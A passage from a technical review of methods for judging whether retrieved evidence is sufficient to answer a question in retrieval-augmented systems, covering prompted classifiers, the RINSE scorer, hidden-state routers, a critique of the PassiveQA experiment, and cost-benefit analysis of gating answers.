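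|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 87.8 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| MuSiQue-Ans | 64.9 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| MuSiQue-Full | 59.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
| BBC | 63.9 | 66.9 | 78.8 |
| Yelp | 61.8 | 56.4 | 68.5 |
| Reddit | 59.5 | 58.2 | 69.7 |
| QA2 | 67.9 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| BanditQA | 80.7 | 81.8 | 83.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 69.5 |
| FaithEval | 78.1 | 69.0 | 57.6 |

Asking about gaps first performed best on nine of the eleven datasets. The gains were small on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where most questions require finding specific facts, and larger on MuSiQue's longer chains and the more open-ended questions about BBC, Yelp and Reddit texts.

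The comparison doesn't show that asking about gaps causes the improvement, because the gap-first method reads the context six times and the direct method reads it once. A fairer baseline would run the direct prompt several times and take the majority label. The middle column also weakens the case for a separate judgement, since asking the model to answer or decline beat asking for a label on six of the datasets.

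The two losses have more to do with what counts as sufficient. In one case, FaithEval asked what teachers are at high risk for and removed the sentence about burnout from the passage. The passage still named occupational stress as a hazard of the job. The method accepted this as an answer, but the gold label was "insufficient". The method's judgment is defensible under the formal definition of sufficiency from Joren and colleagues.

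When Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to reject inferences and accept only explicit statements, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90.2% on FaithEval. They used only the part of FaithEval in which the context lacks the answer, so a classifier that called every context insufficient would score 100%. They report results for the strict prompt only on these two datasets, so it isn't clear how much accuracy it would lose on questions that require inference.

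## Small scorers and readings of a model's internal states

Most of these classifiers require a language model to generate text, even if only a label. When Chen and colleagues ran the sufficiency prompt from Joren and colleagues on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the typical verdict took 5.6 seconds on one GPU because the model wrote out its reasoning first. With their shorter yes-or-no prompt, the same model took 32 milliseconds.

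Two recent methods also classify answerability without generating text. RINSE, the small classifier that Chen and colleagues put in front of 12 generators, adds up three scores. Huq and colleagues' router predicts the label from a language model's internal states just before the model starts to answer.

### RINSE's three readers

RINSE ("Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence") scores the question and passages with three components, called readers. Each one targets a different way that evidence can be insufficient.

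The content-coverage reader checks whether the passages support every part of the question. It splits the question into overlapping four-token windows and finds the best match for each among the passages. It scores matches by shared words, with rare words counting for more, and by the output of a reranker, a 118-million-parameter model that rates how relevant a passage is. Each match must come from a single source, so text from different documents can't be combined into one match. A small trained formula turns all the match scores into one number. With the director and award passages about *Parasite*, the window containing "born" should match poorly.

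The answer-span reader is a 125-million-parameter model that either picks out a stretch of text as the answer or chooses "no answer". RINSE computes a margin for each passage and keeps the highest:

margin = score of the best stretch of text − score of "no answer"

The award passage, with its "2019", could fool this reader.

The cross-passage reader, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reads the question together with the reranker's five highest-rated passages. RINSE takes the reader's hidden state (the vector that a layer computes for each token) for the last input token at layer 17 of 28, scales it to length 1, and computes its inner product with a fixed direction. Chen and colleagues found this direction by averaging the differences between hidden states for sufficient and insufficient contexts in their training data. A context scores well if its hidden state points the same way as those of sufficient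 contexts.

### Correcting for the number of passages

The raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages, because a larger set has more chances to contain a good match. RINSE subtracts the score it would expect for a set of that size, puts the three results on the same scale and adds them:

s(q, E) = Σᵣ [hᵣ(q, E) − cᵣ(|E|) − μᵣ] / σᵣ

Here q is the question, E is the set of passages and |E| is their number. For each reader r, hᵣ is the raw score, cᵣ is the correction for the number of passages, and μᵣ and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores in the training data. The correction grows with log(1 + |E|), so each extra passage adds less to it than the one before.

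The training sets contain at most 22 passages, but some sets in NeoQA, a dataset of invented news stories, contain 120. To extend the correction for the answer-span and cross-passage readers, Chen and colleagues padded the training sets with up to 100 passages from other questions, which changes a set's size but not its label. This padding and a change to how they trained the cross-passage reader together raised pairwise accuracy on NeoQA from 0.673 to 0.773. They tried out these changes on a separate part of NeoQA, so NeoQA is a slightly easier test of RINSE than the other datasets.

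All three readers have equal weight because the best one varies by dataset, and the kind of gap isn't known in a live system.

### How well RINSE ranks evidence

The table gives pairwise accuracy on six datasets. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues refitted the content reader's formula, the direction and the scaling without any examples from that dataset. They trained the answer-span reader once, on Natural Questions.

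| Dataset | RINSE | GPT-6 Luna, sufficiency prompt | Self-RAG | 1.5B model, sufficiency prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.684 | 0.799 | 0.752 | 0.539 |
| IIRC | 0.926 | 0.813 | 0.688 | 0.584 |
| NeoQA | 0.773 | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.514 |
| HotpotQA | 0.853 | 0.764 | 0.696 | 0.521 |
| MuSiQue | 0.813 | 0.788 | 0.759 | 0.514 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.973 | 0.864 | 0.939 | 0.567 |
| Average | 0.837 | 0.784 | 0.746 | 0.540 |

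Self-RAG trains a model to grade retrieved passages and its own answers. This test uses only the model's relevance grades, so the gap between Self-RAG and RINSE partly reflects the difference between relevance and sufficiency. On IIRC, where RINSE has its largest lead over GPT-6 Luna, sufficient contexts usually contain more passages than insufficient ones, and the two methods scored about the same (0.77) on pairs with equal numbers of passages.

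RINSE does worst on SQuAD 2.0, where it trails both GPT-6 Luna and Self-RAG. The dataset's unanswerable questions share the passage's vocabulary, so the content reader scores only 0.579 by itself, and the other two readers do better without it (0.716). On NeoQA, the answer-span reader does little better than chance because the articles that remain after a necessary one is deleted still contain many plausible answers. The content reader alone (0.799) beats the full sum there. Even so, dropping any one reader lowers the average across the six datasets, to between 0.779 and 0.817.

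*Signed but Steerable* (2026) found a similar reversal between two small scorers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, a no-answer margin much like RINSE's scored 0.86 on SQuAD and 0.70 on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. A relevance ranker scored 0.63 on SQuAD and 0.83 on MS MARCO. Each scorer did better on the dataset it was trained on, so operators should test a small scorer on their own questions before relying on it.

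### What ties do to the comparison

GPT-6 Luna answers yes or no, so it can give both contexts in a pair the same label. It did so in 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Pairwise accuracy counts each of these ties as half a correct answer. If Luna ranked 58 of 100 pairs correctly, reversed 2 and tied 40, its pairwise accuracy would be (58 + 20)/100 = 0.78, even though it was right in 58 of the 60 untied pairs. By the same arithmetic, Luna must have been right in about 99% of the untied pairs from new Wikipedia articles.

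The ties are still errors, because a tie means that Luna mislabelled one of the two contexts. But RINSE gets full credit for any difference in the right direction, however small, and a small difference may be of little use in a live system, which has only one context to score and must use the same threshold for every question. For yes-or-no labels, pairwise accuracy equals the average of the accuracy on the sufficient and the insufficient members of the pairs, so Luna's 0.784 already measures its performance as a gate. RINSE's 0.837 doesn't measure performance with a fixed threshold, and in the test with 12 generators, RINSE with such a threshold stopped only about a fifth of the answers it should have stopped.

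A fairer comparison would either apply a threshold to RINSE's scores or get a graded score from Luna. A graded score could make a large difference, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.540 with written labels to 0.664 with the probabilities of "yes" and "no", although the prompt wording also changed.

RINSE's lead was smaller on real search results. Chen and colleagues collected 3,149 pairs in which one search method had found all the supporting passages and another hadn't. RINSE averaged 0.813 on these, Luna 0.800 and Self-RAG 0.674. Adding 20 irrelevant passages to every context lowered RINSE's average on the six datasets from 0.847 to 0.804, and its score on IIRC from 0.925 to 0.790.

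The main reason to use RINSE is therefore its efficiency. It roughly matches a frontier model at ranking evidence, takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one GPU, and needs no outside service. The slowest 5% of cases take at least 603 milliseconds, mostly because of the reranker.

### A router that reads one layer

The last token's hidden state can draw on the entire prompt, and the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) found that a simple classifier could predict from hidden states whether a question was answerable, even when the model went on to hallucinate an answer.

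Huq and colleagues use this to predict their three labels, "answer", "refuse" and "conflict". Their router is a logistic regression, which multiplies the numbers in the hidden state h by learned weights and converts the totals into probabilities:

P(label k) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

Each label k has its own weights wₖ and constant bₖ. They trained a separate regression for every layer, and another on the output of one of the layer's internal parts, then kept whichever did best on a set of validation questions. Training the regressions doesn't change the language model.

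The 7,173 test cases come from 2,391 questions in three existing datasets, each paired with three different contexts. Every context has five documents. The "answer" version includes the document that supports the answer, the "refuse" version leaves it out, and the "conflict" version includes both that document and a copy with a different answer. Invented names replace the original ones in the documents so that models can't answer from memory.

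The table shows 6 of the 16 models. The false-answer rate is the share of "refuse" and "conflict" cases that the router labels "answer".

| Model | Accuracy of best prompt | Accuracy of router | Router's false-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
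| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Accuracy reached 0.91 for two models, and false-answer rates ranged from 0.06 to 0.14 across all 16. A router with a separate "conflict" label gave fewer false answers than a two-label version on all ten of the models where the two were compared.

For most models, the best layer was near the middle, but in the smallest and largest models, useful information was available earlier. Middle layers probably work best in most models because early layers deal mainly with the wording and late ones with producing the next word.

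### Is the comparison with prompts fair?

The router was trained on about 5,000 cases built the same way as the test cases, while the prompts included no examples. Many of the prompts also scored close to 0.33, the score expected from guessing among three labels. These low scores reflect how well the models follow instructions more than how well they judge evidence. Five of the 16 models are base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and Huq and colleagues observed that such models tended to answer no matter what the prompt told them to do.

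All but one of the models also had only 64 tokens for their responses. GPT-OSS-20b, a reasoning model, had 1,024, and its best prompt equalled the router. So the results are good evidence that hidden states contain information about the context, but much weaker evidence that a router beats a good prompt on a capable model.

A trained classifier that reads the text would be a better baseline. Huq and colleagues trained one on word frequencies, and it scored 0.356, so word choice doesn't reveal the labels. But word frequencies are a poor way to detect nearly identical documents, and every "conflict" case contains two. A router could detect that repetition without considering the question. The "refuse" cases may also be easier than real gaps, because they leave out the key document and replace it with documents from other questions.

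*ChainCheck* (2026) shows that a constructed test can be misleading. On contexts made from HotpotQA, a scorer that processed passages one at a time, and so had no access to the chain of evidence, still reached a near-perfect 0.997.

The router's accuracy dropped modestly after software translated the documents into another language and back, to 0.83 for Qwen3-4B and 0.80 for a Granite model, although this test had only 60 cases. Accuracy dropped more when the question came before the documents instead of after them. It also dropped more when a router trained on five documents was given 20, falling from 0.86 to 0.81 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.84 to 0.68 for Llama 3.2 3B.

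### Results on natural data

Huq and colleagues also ran four of the routers on RAGTruth without retraining them. Macro F1 was only 0.63–0.65, so the accuracy of 0.84–0.92 is weaker evidence than it seems that the method works on natural data.

The test had only two labels, since RAGTruth doesn't mark conflicts, and one was much more common than the other. This is why Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 0.91 but a macro F1 of 0.63. These figures imply an F1 of about 0.95 for the common label and 0.31 for the rare one. Out of every 100 cases, the router was right about 89 with the common label and 2 with the rare one, and wrong about 9. Always giving the common label would have been right 89–98% of the time, so the router may have done no better than that.

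RAGTruth is also an odd test of sufficiency, because Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark unsupported statements in models' responses, not judge whether the passages were enough to answer the question. A model can add an unsupported detail even when the context is sufficient. Huq and colleagues don't explain how they derived their labels.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) provides a clearer test of whether these methods transfer. It compares a logistic regression with a single direction, found by subtracting the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. This is close to what RINSE's cross-passage reader does. On the dataset used for training, the regression found about 87% of the unanswerable questions and the direction about 83%. On unfamiliar datasets, the regression's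 figure dropped by 30.2% on average and the direction's by only 7.4%.

The direction still separated answerable from unanswerable questions on new datasets, but the best threshold changed. After Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using labelled examples from the new dataset, performance was on average only 2.6% below that of a direction found on that dataset. However, the regression transferred better than the direction to MuSiQue. When they checked 100 of the direction's errors by hand, they found that 26 were mistakes in the datasets' labels.

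*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. A linear classifier on Gemma 2's hidden states was about 90% accurate on SQuAD. It also did well at recognising equations with an unknown variable, but badly on questions that depended on whether the model knew a celebrity. That last test concerns what the model learned in training more than the evidence it is given, so the failure matters less for a sufficiency check.

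### Choosing a method

| Method | Access to weights | Training data | Cost of a verdict | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted large model | None | None | A full model call | Written reasoning |
| RINSE | Only its own small models | 13,600 labelled cases, plus about 91,000 question-and-passage pairs for the answer-span reader | 36.5 ms at the median | Three scores, and how well each part of the question matched |
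| Activation router | The model whose hidden states it reads | About 5,000 labelled cases per model | Very little if the generator reads the same prompt anyway | A probability for each label |

An activation router suits an open-model generator because the generator has to process the prompt anyway, and the regression adds almost no computation. However, the router depends on the model it was trained on. Among OLMo 2 variants, routers transferred between the fine-tuned versions but not to or from the base model, so an operator should expect to retrain the router after changing models.

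If the generator is available only through an API, the operator can't see its hidden states, but can run a separate open model on the same text and use that model's states instead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) checks finished answers this way, with a logistic regression on the hidden states of an "observer" model that generates no text. RINSE's cross-passage reader does much the same before there is an answer. Both methods require an extra pass through the observer.

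Neither RINSE nor the router explains its verdicts well. The router might report an 85% probability of "refuse" for the *Parasite* question without indicating that the director's date of birth is missing. RINSE's content reader could at least identify the part of the question with the weakest match, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this use. A system that needs to write a follow-up search or a clarifying question will probably still have to call a larger model.

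## A test of the three-label classifier inside a full pipeline

Most of the scores so far come from classifiers tested alone or in front of a generator that could only answer or refuse. Baidya's PassiveQA experiment (April 2026) puts a classifier with the labels "answerable", "needs clarification" and "not answerable" inside a complete system that answers, asks for clarification or abstains.

Baidya compared three pipelines built on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 900 held-out cases. The correct action was to answer in 300 cases, ask in 300 and abstain in 300. The cases came from HotpotQA, QuAC (conversations about Wikipedia articles), ShARC (questions about government rules) and ContractNLI (statements about contracts). Baidya then fine-tuned the same model to choose the action, and concluded that a system has to learn this behaviour in training. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion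 or show how well the classifier works.

### From one prompt to six rules

The baseline pipeline retrieves passages and puts them into a single prompt that tells the model to choose an action and respond. The enhanced pipeline adds keyword matching to the search, rewrites the question, reorders the results and trims them to the relevant sentences. It also asks the model to check its choice of action, which changed the choice in 12.7% of cases.

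The gated pipeline chooses the action before the model writes a response. It starts by computing four scores:

- Confidence is a reranker's relevance score for the best passage, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Word overlap is the share of the question's content words that appear in the passages.
- Ambiguity combines five rough signs that the question is unclear.
- Conflict is how dissimilar the vectors of the top four passages are.

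A separate call then asks the model only whether the context is sufficient, and the model returns one of the three labels. Finally, the software goes through six rules and follows the first one that applies:

1. If conflict is above 0.70, ask.
2. If confidence is below 0.35 and word overlap is below 0.30, abstain.
3. If ambiguity is above 0.45, ask.
4. If the classifier returned "not answerable", abstain.
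5. If the classifier returned "needs clarification", ask.
6. Otherwise, answer.

Suppose a user with fourteen months of service asks about redundancy pay, and the search finds only passages on how employers choose which jobs to cut. These passages are on topic and share words with the question, so the second rule probably won't apply. The classifier may correctly return "not answerable", but if the ambiguity score is above 0.45, the system ignores the classifier and asks the user a question.

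### A more reluctant system

| | Baseline | Enhanced | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.0% | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| Macro F1 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 35.3% |
| Recall for "ask" | 2.0% | 12.0% | 40.0% |
| Recall for "abstain" | 26.0% | 9.0% | 13.3% |
| Coverage | 67.3% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 42.7% | 51.7% | 33.8% |

The first two pipelines were hardly more accurate than a system that always answered, which would score 33.3% on this test. The gated pipeline gained four points of accuracy and almost nine of macro F1, mostly because it asked the user for information far more often. But it recognised only about half as many of the "abstain" cases as the baseline. Of the 150 "abstain" cases in Baidya's error counts, the gated pipeline answered 87 and declined 20, which leaves 43 in which it asked for information that wouldn't have helped.

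The table doesn't give recall for "answer", but the three actions are equally common, so accuracy is the average of the three recalls. Recall for "answer" is therefore 74% for the baseline (3 × 34 − 2 − 26) and about 61% for the gated pipeline. Coverage then implies that the baseline answered in 64% of the cases where it should have asked or abstained, and the gated pipeline in 51%. The gate reduced answering by about 13 points both in cases that called for an answer and in cases that didn't, so it made the system answer less often but hardly improved its ability to distinguish between the two.

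The hallucination rates also appear to measure how often a pipeline answers cases that should not get an answer. Two-thirds of the cases are of this kind, and the baseline answered 64% of them, or 42.7% of all cases, which is exactly its reported hallucination rate. The same calculation reproduces the rates for the other two pipelines. If so, a true and well-supported answer to a case labelled "ask" counts as a hallucination, and an invented answer to a case labelled "answer" doesn't. The fall from 42.7% to 33.8% then reflects fewer answers to cases that should not get one, and may have nothing to do with how many false statements the system made.

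The paper's text and this table give different results for the baseline. In the text, the baseline's recall is 12% for "ask" and 9% for "abstain", which would mean the gate slightly improved abstention. The table is probably right, because the text seems to repeat the enhanced pipeline's results as the baseline's. According to the text, the baseline answered 81, 75 and 80 of every 100 cases with the three labels. That gives a coverage of 78.7%, which is the enhanced pipeline's coverage in the table.

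The number of cases is also uncertain. With 300 cases per action, the error counts should be out of 300, but they are out of 100 for the baseline and out of 150 for the gated pipeline. The pipelines may not all have run on the same cases.

### What the classifier contributed

Baidya doesn't report the classifier's own accuracy or how often each rule decided the outcome. The higher recall for "ask" and the low recall for "abstain" could each come from the classifier, the ambiguity score or the conflict score. Two more runs would have helped to separate these effects, one in which the classifier alone determined the action and one without the fourth and fifth rules.

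The conflict rule is the most doubtful, because dissimilar passages don't necessarily contradict each other. The rule can also miss real contradictions between passages with almost identical wording, such as when one page says employees qualify for redundancy pay after two years and another says one year. Their vectors will be close together, so the conflict score will be low and the rule won't apply.

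Encoders can miss even a direct negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes two nearly identical sentences about grant funding whose vectors had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one raised the similarity to 0.98. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) tested a different encoder and also found that a reference answer and its negation remained highly similar.

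A high conflict score more likely means that the passages are about different things. This can happen when a multi-hop question needs facts from unrelated articles, and the system should then answer. It can also happen when the search finds nothing useful and returns a mix of weak matches, and the system should then abstain or search again. The rule makes the system ask in both cases, and it overrides everything else because it comes first.

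### Where "ask" and "abstain" come from

Baidya derived the correct actions from labels that other researchers created for other purposes. The conversion works worst for "ask", because most "ask" cases come from a QuAC tag unrelated to clarification.

In *QuAC*, Choi, He and colleagues (2018) paired crowd workers as students and teachers. The student asked questions about a section of a Wikipedia article without seeing it, and the teacher answered with excerpts. The teacher also marked whether the student should, could or should not ask a follow-up question, to steer the conversation towards the important or interesting parts of the article. A separate tag recorded whether the section answered the question.

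Baidya labels a turn "ask" if the teacher encouraged a follow-up. In one conversation, a student asks about the origin of Daffy Duck, and the teacher replies that he first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*. If the teacher encouraged a follow-up there, the correct action in Baidya's data is to ask the user for clarification, even though the question was clear and the text answered it. The teacher's tag is about what the student should ask next, but the system has to decide whether it needs clarification from the user now.

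Baidya counts about 45,500 "ask" cases in the merged data. About 6,800 come from ShARC and none from HotpotQA or ContractNLI, so QuAC's follow-up tag accounts for about 85%. Baidya built the planner's training data from a smaller, rebalanced set, in which the tag must still account for at least 60% of "ask" cases. If the 900 test cases have a similar mix, much of the rise in recall for "ask" came from requests to clarify questions that a passage already answered.

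ShARC's own "ask" cases are much better. For *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018) had people write questions that left out a fact the rule depends on, such as how long someone has been working abroad. An unknown length of service is the same kind of gap.

The "abstain" labels have a different problem because they describe the original text, not what the search returns. To create ShARC's "irrelevant" cases, Saeidi and colleagues paired a rule with a random question written for another document. Baidya's pipelines search a pooled index, which may well contain the rule the question was written for. If the search finds it, "abstain" is no longer the right action.

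*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) has a similar weakness. It compares the same 17 statements with each of 607 non-disclosure agreements, and Baidya labels a case "abstain" if the agreement doesn't mention the subject. One of Baidya's questions is whether "the contract" prohibits reverse engineering, without identifying the contract. A search of the pooled index could return a clause from another agreement, and the system would then lose credit for answering from it. Some of the low recall for "abstain" may therefore come from the labels rather than the models.

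### The fine-tuned planner

Baidya fine-tuned Mistral on 9,000 examples to serve as the planner. The planner takes as input the question, any earlier conversation, facts from a knowledge graph, and lists of known and missing variables, but not the retrieved passages. It then writes four steps of reasoning and chooses an action.

The planner's macro F1 was 55.6%, about 20 points above the gated pipeline's. Its F1 was 71.2% for "answer", 63.4% for "abstain" and 32.6% for "ask". Recall for "abstain" was 58.1%. Baidya takes the improvement as confirmation that the behaviour has to come from training, but the two systems were evaluated on different tests.

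The planner's test set has 5,218 cases, 24% labelled "answer", 39% "ask" and 37% "abstain". The number Baidya actually scored may be smaller, since one error count refers to 15 of 30 "ask" cases. Before splitting the data, Baidya filtered out 26,164 of about 61,000 cases. These included 14,386 "answer" cases for which the knowledge graph supplied nothing, almost half of all "answer" cases. A live system would still receive such questions, and the planner is instructed to abstain by default when the graph is empty.

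The planner's input also revealed part of the label. GPT-4o-mini listed the missing variables for every dataset except ShARC, and Baidya required the list to be empty for every "answer" case, so any entry rules out "answer". The graph facts depended on the label too. Baidya's software added placeholders for missing information to "ask" cases and removed them from "answer" cases. Because of the filtering, the 39.3% of test cases without any graph facts can't be "answer" cases either.

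The test inputs appear to have been built the same way as the training inputs. The training, validation and test sets add up exactly to the filtered data, and the average number of missing variables is 0.80 in both training and test cases. Since the "answer" cases have no missing variables, the other cases average about one each.

One of Baidya's error examples is evidence against this, because it shows a placeholder in an "answer" case. But the examples may not be real test cases, since another, attributed to QuAC, involves a keynote from 2019, the year after QuAC came out.

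The planner evidently didn't make full use of these clues, since its F1 for "answer" would otherwise have been higher. But a live system would have to fill in the missing variables without knowing the correct action. Working out what is missing is most of the answerability judgement, so the test left out much of the task.

Training may also have taught the planner patterns in the datasets that the untrained pipelines could not have learned. Every HotpotQA case is labelled "answer", so the planner can label these cases correctly just by recognising the style of the question. On ContractNLI, Koreeda and Manning found that a baseline that never reads the contract, and gives each of the 17 statements its most common label, is right 67.4% of the time.

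ShARC also has shortcuts. Verma, Sharma and colleagues (*Neural Conversational QA*, 2019) wrote a program that uses a few hand-written rules to exploit patterns in the data, such as how often questions with no background information are "irrelevant". It chose the right type of response 63.7% of the time, compared with 66.0–68.6% for three trained neural models.

The planner was 78.4% accurate on single questions and 25.6% on questions within a conversation. Baidya attributes the drop to a 512-token limit, which often cut off the earlier conversation. That probably contributed, but the conversational questions are also the ones with follow-up labels. When Choi and colleagues trained models to predict the follow-up tag with the full section available, the best model was 61.3% accurate, compared with 56.7% for always choosing the most common tag. A longer limit won't help much if the label depends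 on what a teacher found interesting.

### Does the decision have to come from training?

In the abstract, Baidya calls the results strong evidence that a model must learn this decision in training and that the operator can't impose it afterwards. Baidya also says there that the planner reduced hallucination, but the reduction reported in the results, to 33.8%, was for the gated pipeline, which had no fine-tuning.

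Three pipelines can't show the limit of what is possible without training, especially when they share one 7-billion-parameter model and Baidya reports only one set of thresholds. With a stronger model, the autorater prompt from Joren and colleagues produced labels that closely matched those from human raters without any training for the task, although there were only two labels to choose from. IBM's adapters are better evidence that fine-tuning helps small models, because IBM compared the same models with and without them.

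A fair test of Baidya's claim would run the planner and the gated pipeline on the same cases, give both the same retrieved passages, and give neither a field that depends on the correct action. People would also need to label each case after the search, because the correct action depends on what the search returned.

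## What to do with the verdict

Even if a classifier's labels are accurate, the operator has to decide what the system does with them. The simplest choice is a strict gate, where the system answers when the label is "sufficient" and otherwise declines.

A strict gate also blocks correct answers. Leading models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of the questions correctly when Joren and colleagues gave them insufficient context. The researchers therefore call the strict gate "heavy-handed" and propose a softer one.

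### Why models are right without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues examined correct answers to questions whose context the autorater had labelled insufficient, and found several explanations. One is that the model guessed correctly. A guess is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question or a question with two options, such as whether Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members.

Models also combine partial evidence with parametric knowledge. In the *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* example, the model only had to infer which series the game belonged to. In the *Claudine's Return* example, it had to recall the actress's role. Other questions were ambiguous, such as one about the spouse of a cast member from *King of the Mountain*, which has many cast members, but a model could happen to pick the one the question writer had in mind.

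Sometimes the label was the problem. The autorater made mistakes, and so did the model that graded the answers. The context for the question about women's cycling Grand Tours counted as insufficient because the answer took too many steps to work out, but a model that worked through the lists could give an answer that the context supported.

Finally, models had sometimes learned the answer in training, which Joren and colleagues believe explains most of the 35–62%. They don't say how common each explanation was. Models were still often right when the analysis excluded questions they answered correctly without documents, but this filter misses questions a model declined despite having learned the answer. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when given no documents, so the filter had nothing to remove.

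How much harm a strict gate does depends on why some of the blocked answers were correct. Blocking guesses on yes-or-no questions removes about as many wrong answers as right ones. Blocking answers the model recalled from training does more harm, unless the operator needs a document to support every answer. Blocking correct answers because of labelling errors has no benefit, and a better classifier would do it less often.

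### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a correct answer is worth *b* to the operator, a wrong one costs *c*, and abstaining is worth 0. If the generator has probability *p* of being correct, the expected value of an answer is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

The system should answer when this is greater than 0, which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%, and at nine times it is 90%.

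Kalai and colleagues propose putting the same rule into the instructions for tests of language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above *t*. Setting *b* = 1 and *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*) in the formula gives a threshold of *t*. They say the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but that this depends on the problem, the application and the users. The operator of a single system at least knows the application and the users.

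If abstaining carries a penalty *a*, perhaps because the user gives up or phones a support line, the threshold falls to (*c* − *a*)/(*b* + *c*).

A strict gate follows the rule only if *p* is below the threshold for every insufficient context. That is a safe assumption when wrong answers are very harmful, but a poor one when a wrong answer does about as much harm as a correct answer does good. The 35–62% range also understates *p* because it includes questions that the models declined, and the share correct among the answers they gave was higher.

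For some operators, however, a correct answer without support has zero or negative value. The test in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) includes 18 "knowledge-gap canaries", questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the system's documents. Any attempt to answer one counts as a violation, even if the answer is true, because the system is answering from memory and will probably do the same when its memory is wrong. Under this scoring, an answer from insufficient context incurs the penalty *c* whether or not it is correct, so it is not worth giving at any value of *p*. A strict gate is then the right policy if the classifier is accurate.

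### When to ask

Asking the user a question takes a turn, but the reply may raise *p*. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) works out when asking is the best choice for a robot given an unclear instruction. It is best only if the reply reduces the expected loss from the decision by more than the penalty for asking. The calculation has to include the loss from mistakes the robot may still make after the reply.

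*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studies ambiguous references in dialogue. It cites work by Paek and Horvitz in 2000 as the origin of using expected utility to choose between acting and asking. Its own system receives a fixed penalty for each question it asks during training, so a question is worthwhile only if it leads to a better answer.

The redundancy question illustrates this with invented numbers. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −3, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Without the user's length of service, the generator has a 60% chance of being right, so answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and abstaining is better. If the user's reply raises the chance to 95%, answering is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8, so asking first is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

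Some users won't know the missing fact. If a share *r* of them can supply it, and the system declines to answer the rest, asking is worth 0.8 × *r* − 0.1, which is positive if more than one user in eight can reply. The system therefore doesn't need to be very sure that a missing fact is recoverable, so Baidya's distinction between asking and abstaining is easier to apply when asking carries only a small penalty. But if the two-year rule is missing, the user's reply leaves *p* unchanged.

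### A strict gate on 1,000 questions

Averages over many questions show whether a gate is worth having. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 questions have sufficient context, and the generator answers 85% of those correctly and 15% incorrectly. Of the other 400, it answers 40% correctly, 40% incorrectly and 20% not at all.

The gate passes 94% of the sufficient contexts and 8% of the insufficient ones. The scores of Joren and colleagues' autorater on 115 human-labelled cases imply rates close to these. The last three rows give the total value when a correct answer is worth 1.

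| | No gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 670 | 492 |
| Wrong answers | 250 | 97 |
| Coverage | 92% | 59% |
| Selective accuracy | 73% | 83% |
| Value if a wrong answer costs 1 | 420 | 395 |
| Value if a wrong answer costs 2 | 170 | 297 |
| Value if a wrong answer costs 4 | −330 | 103 |

The gate avoids about 153 wrong answers and loses about 178 correct ones. It is therefore worth using only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times the benefit of a correct one (178/153). An operator who looked only at selective accuracy would see a ten-point gain and miss this tradeoff.

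Most of the answers the gate blocks come from insufficient contexts, where it blocks 147 correct answers and 147 wrong ones. It also wrongly blocks 36 sufficient contexts, which would have produced about 31 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. A perfect classifier would let those 36 through, but that would lower the break-even ratio only from 1.2 to 1.

The generator makes a bigger difference. If it answered 60% of the insufficient cases correctly and 20% incorrectly, the gate would help only if a wrong answer did at least about 3.2 times as much harm as a correct one did good. If it answered 35% correctly and 45% incorrectly, the gate would help even if the harm and the good were equal. An operator should therefore measure how the generator performs on insufficient context before adding a strict gate.

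The example also assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent of the generator's. If the sufficient contexts that the classifier rejects are mostly difficult ones, the generator would have got more of them wrong, so the gate loses fewer correct answers than the example suggests. But if the insufficient contexts that the classifier approves are the ones most likely to mislead the generator, the gate also prevents fewer wrong answers.

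### Combining the label with confidence

The softer policy that Joren and colleagues propose, selective generation, treats the label as one of two clues to whether the answer will be correct. The other is the model's own confidence, which they measured in two ways:

- For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge five times whether the answer was correct.
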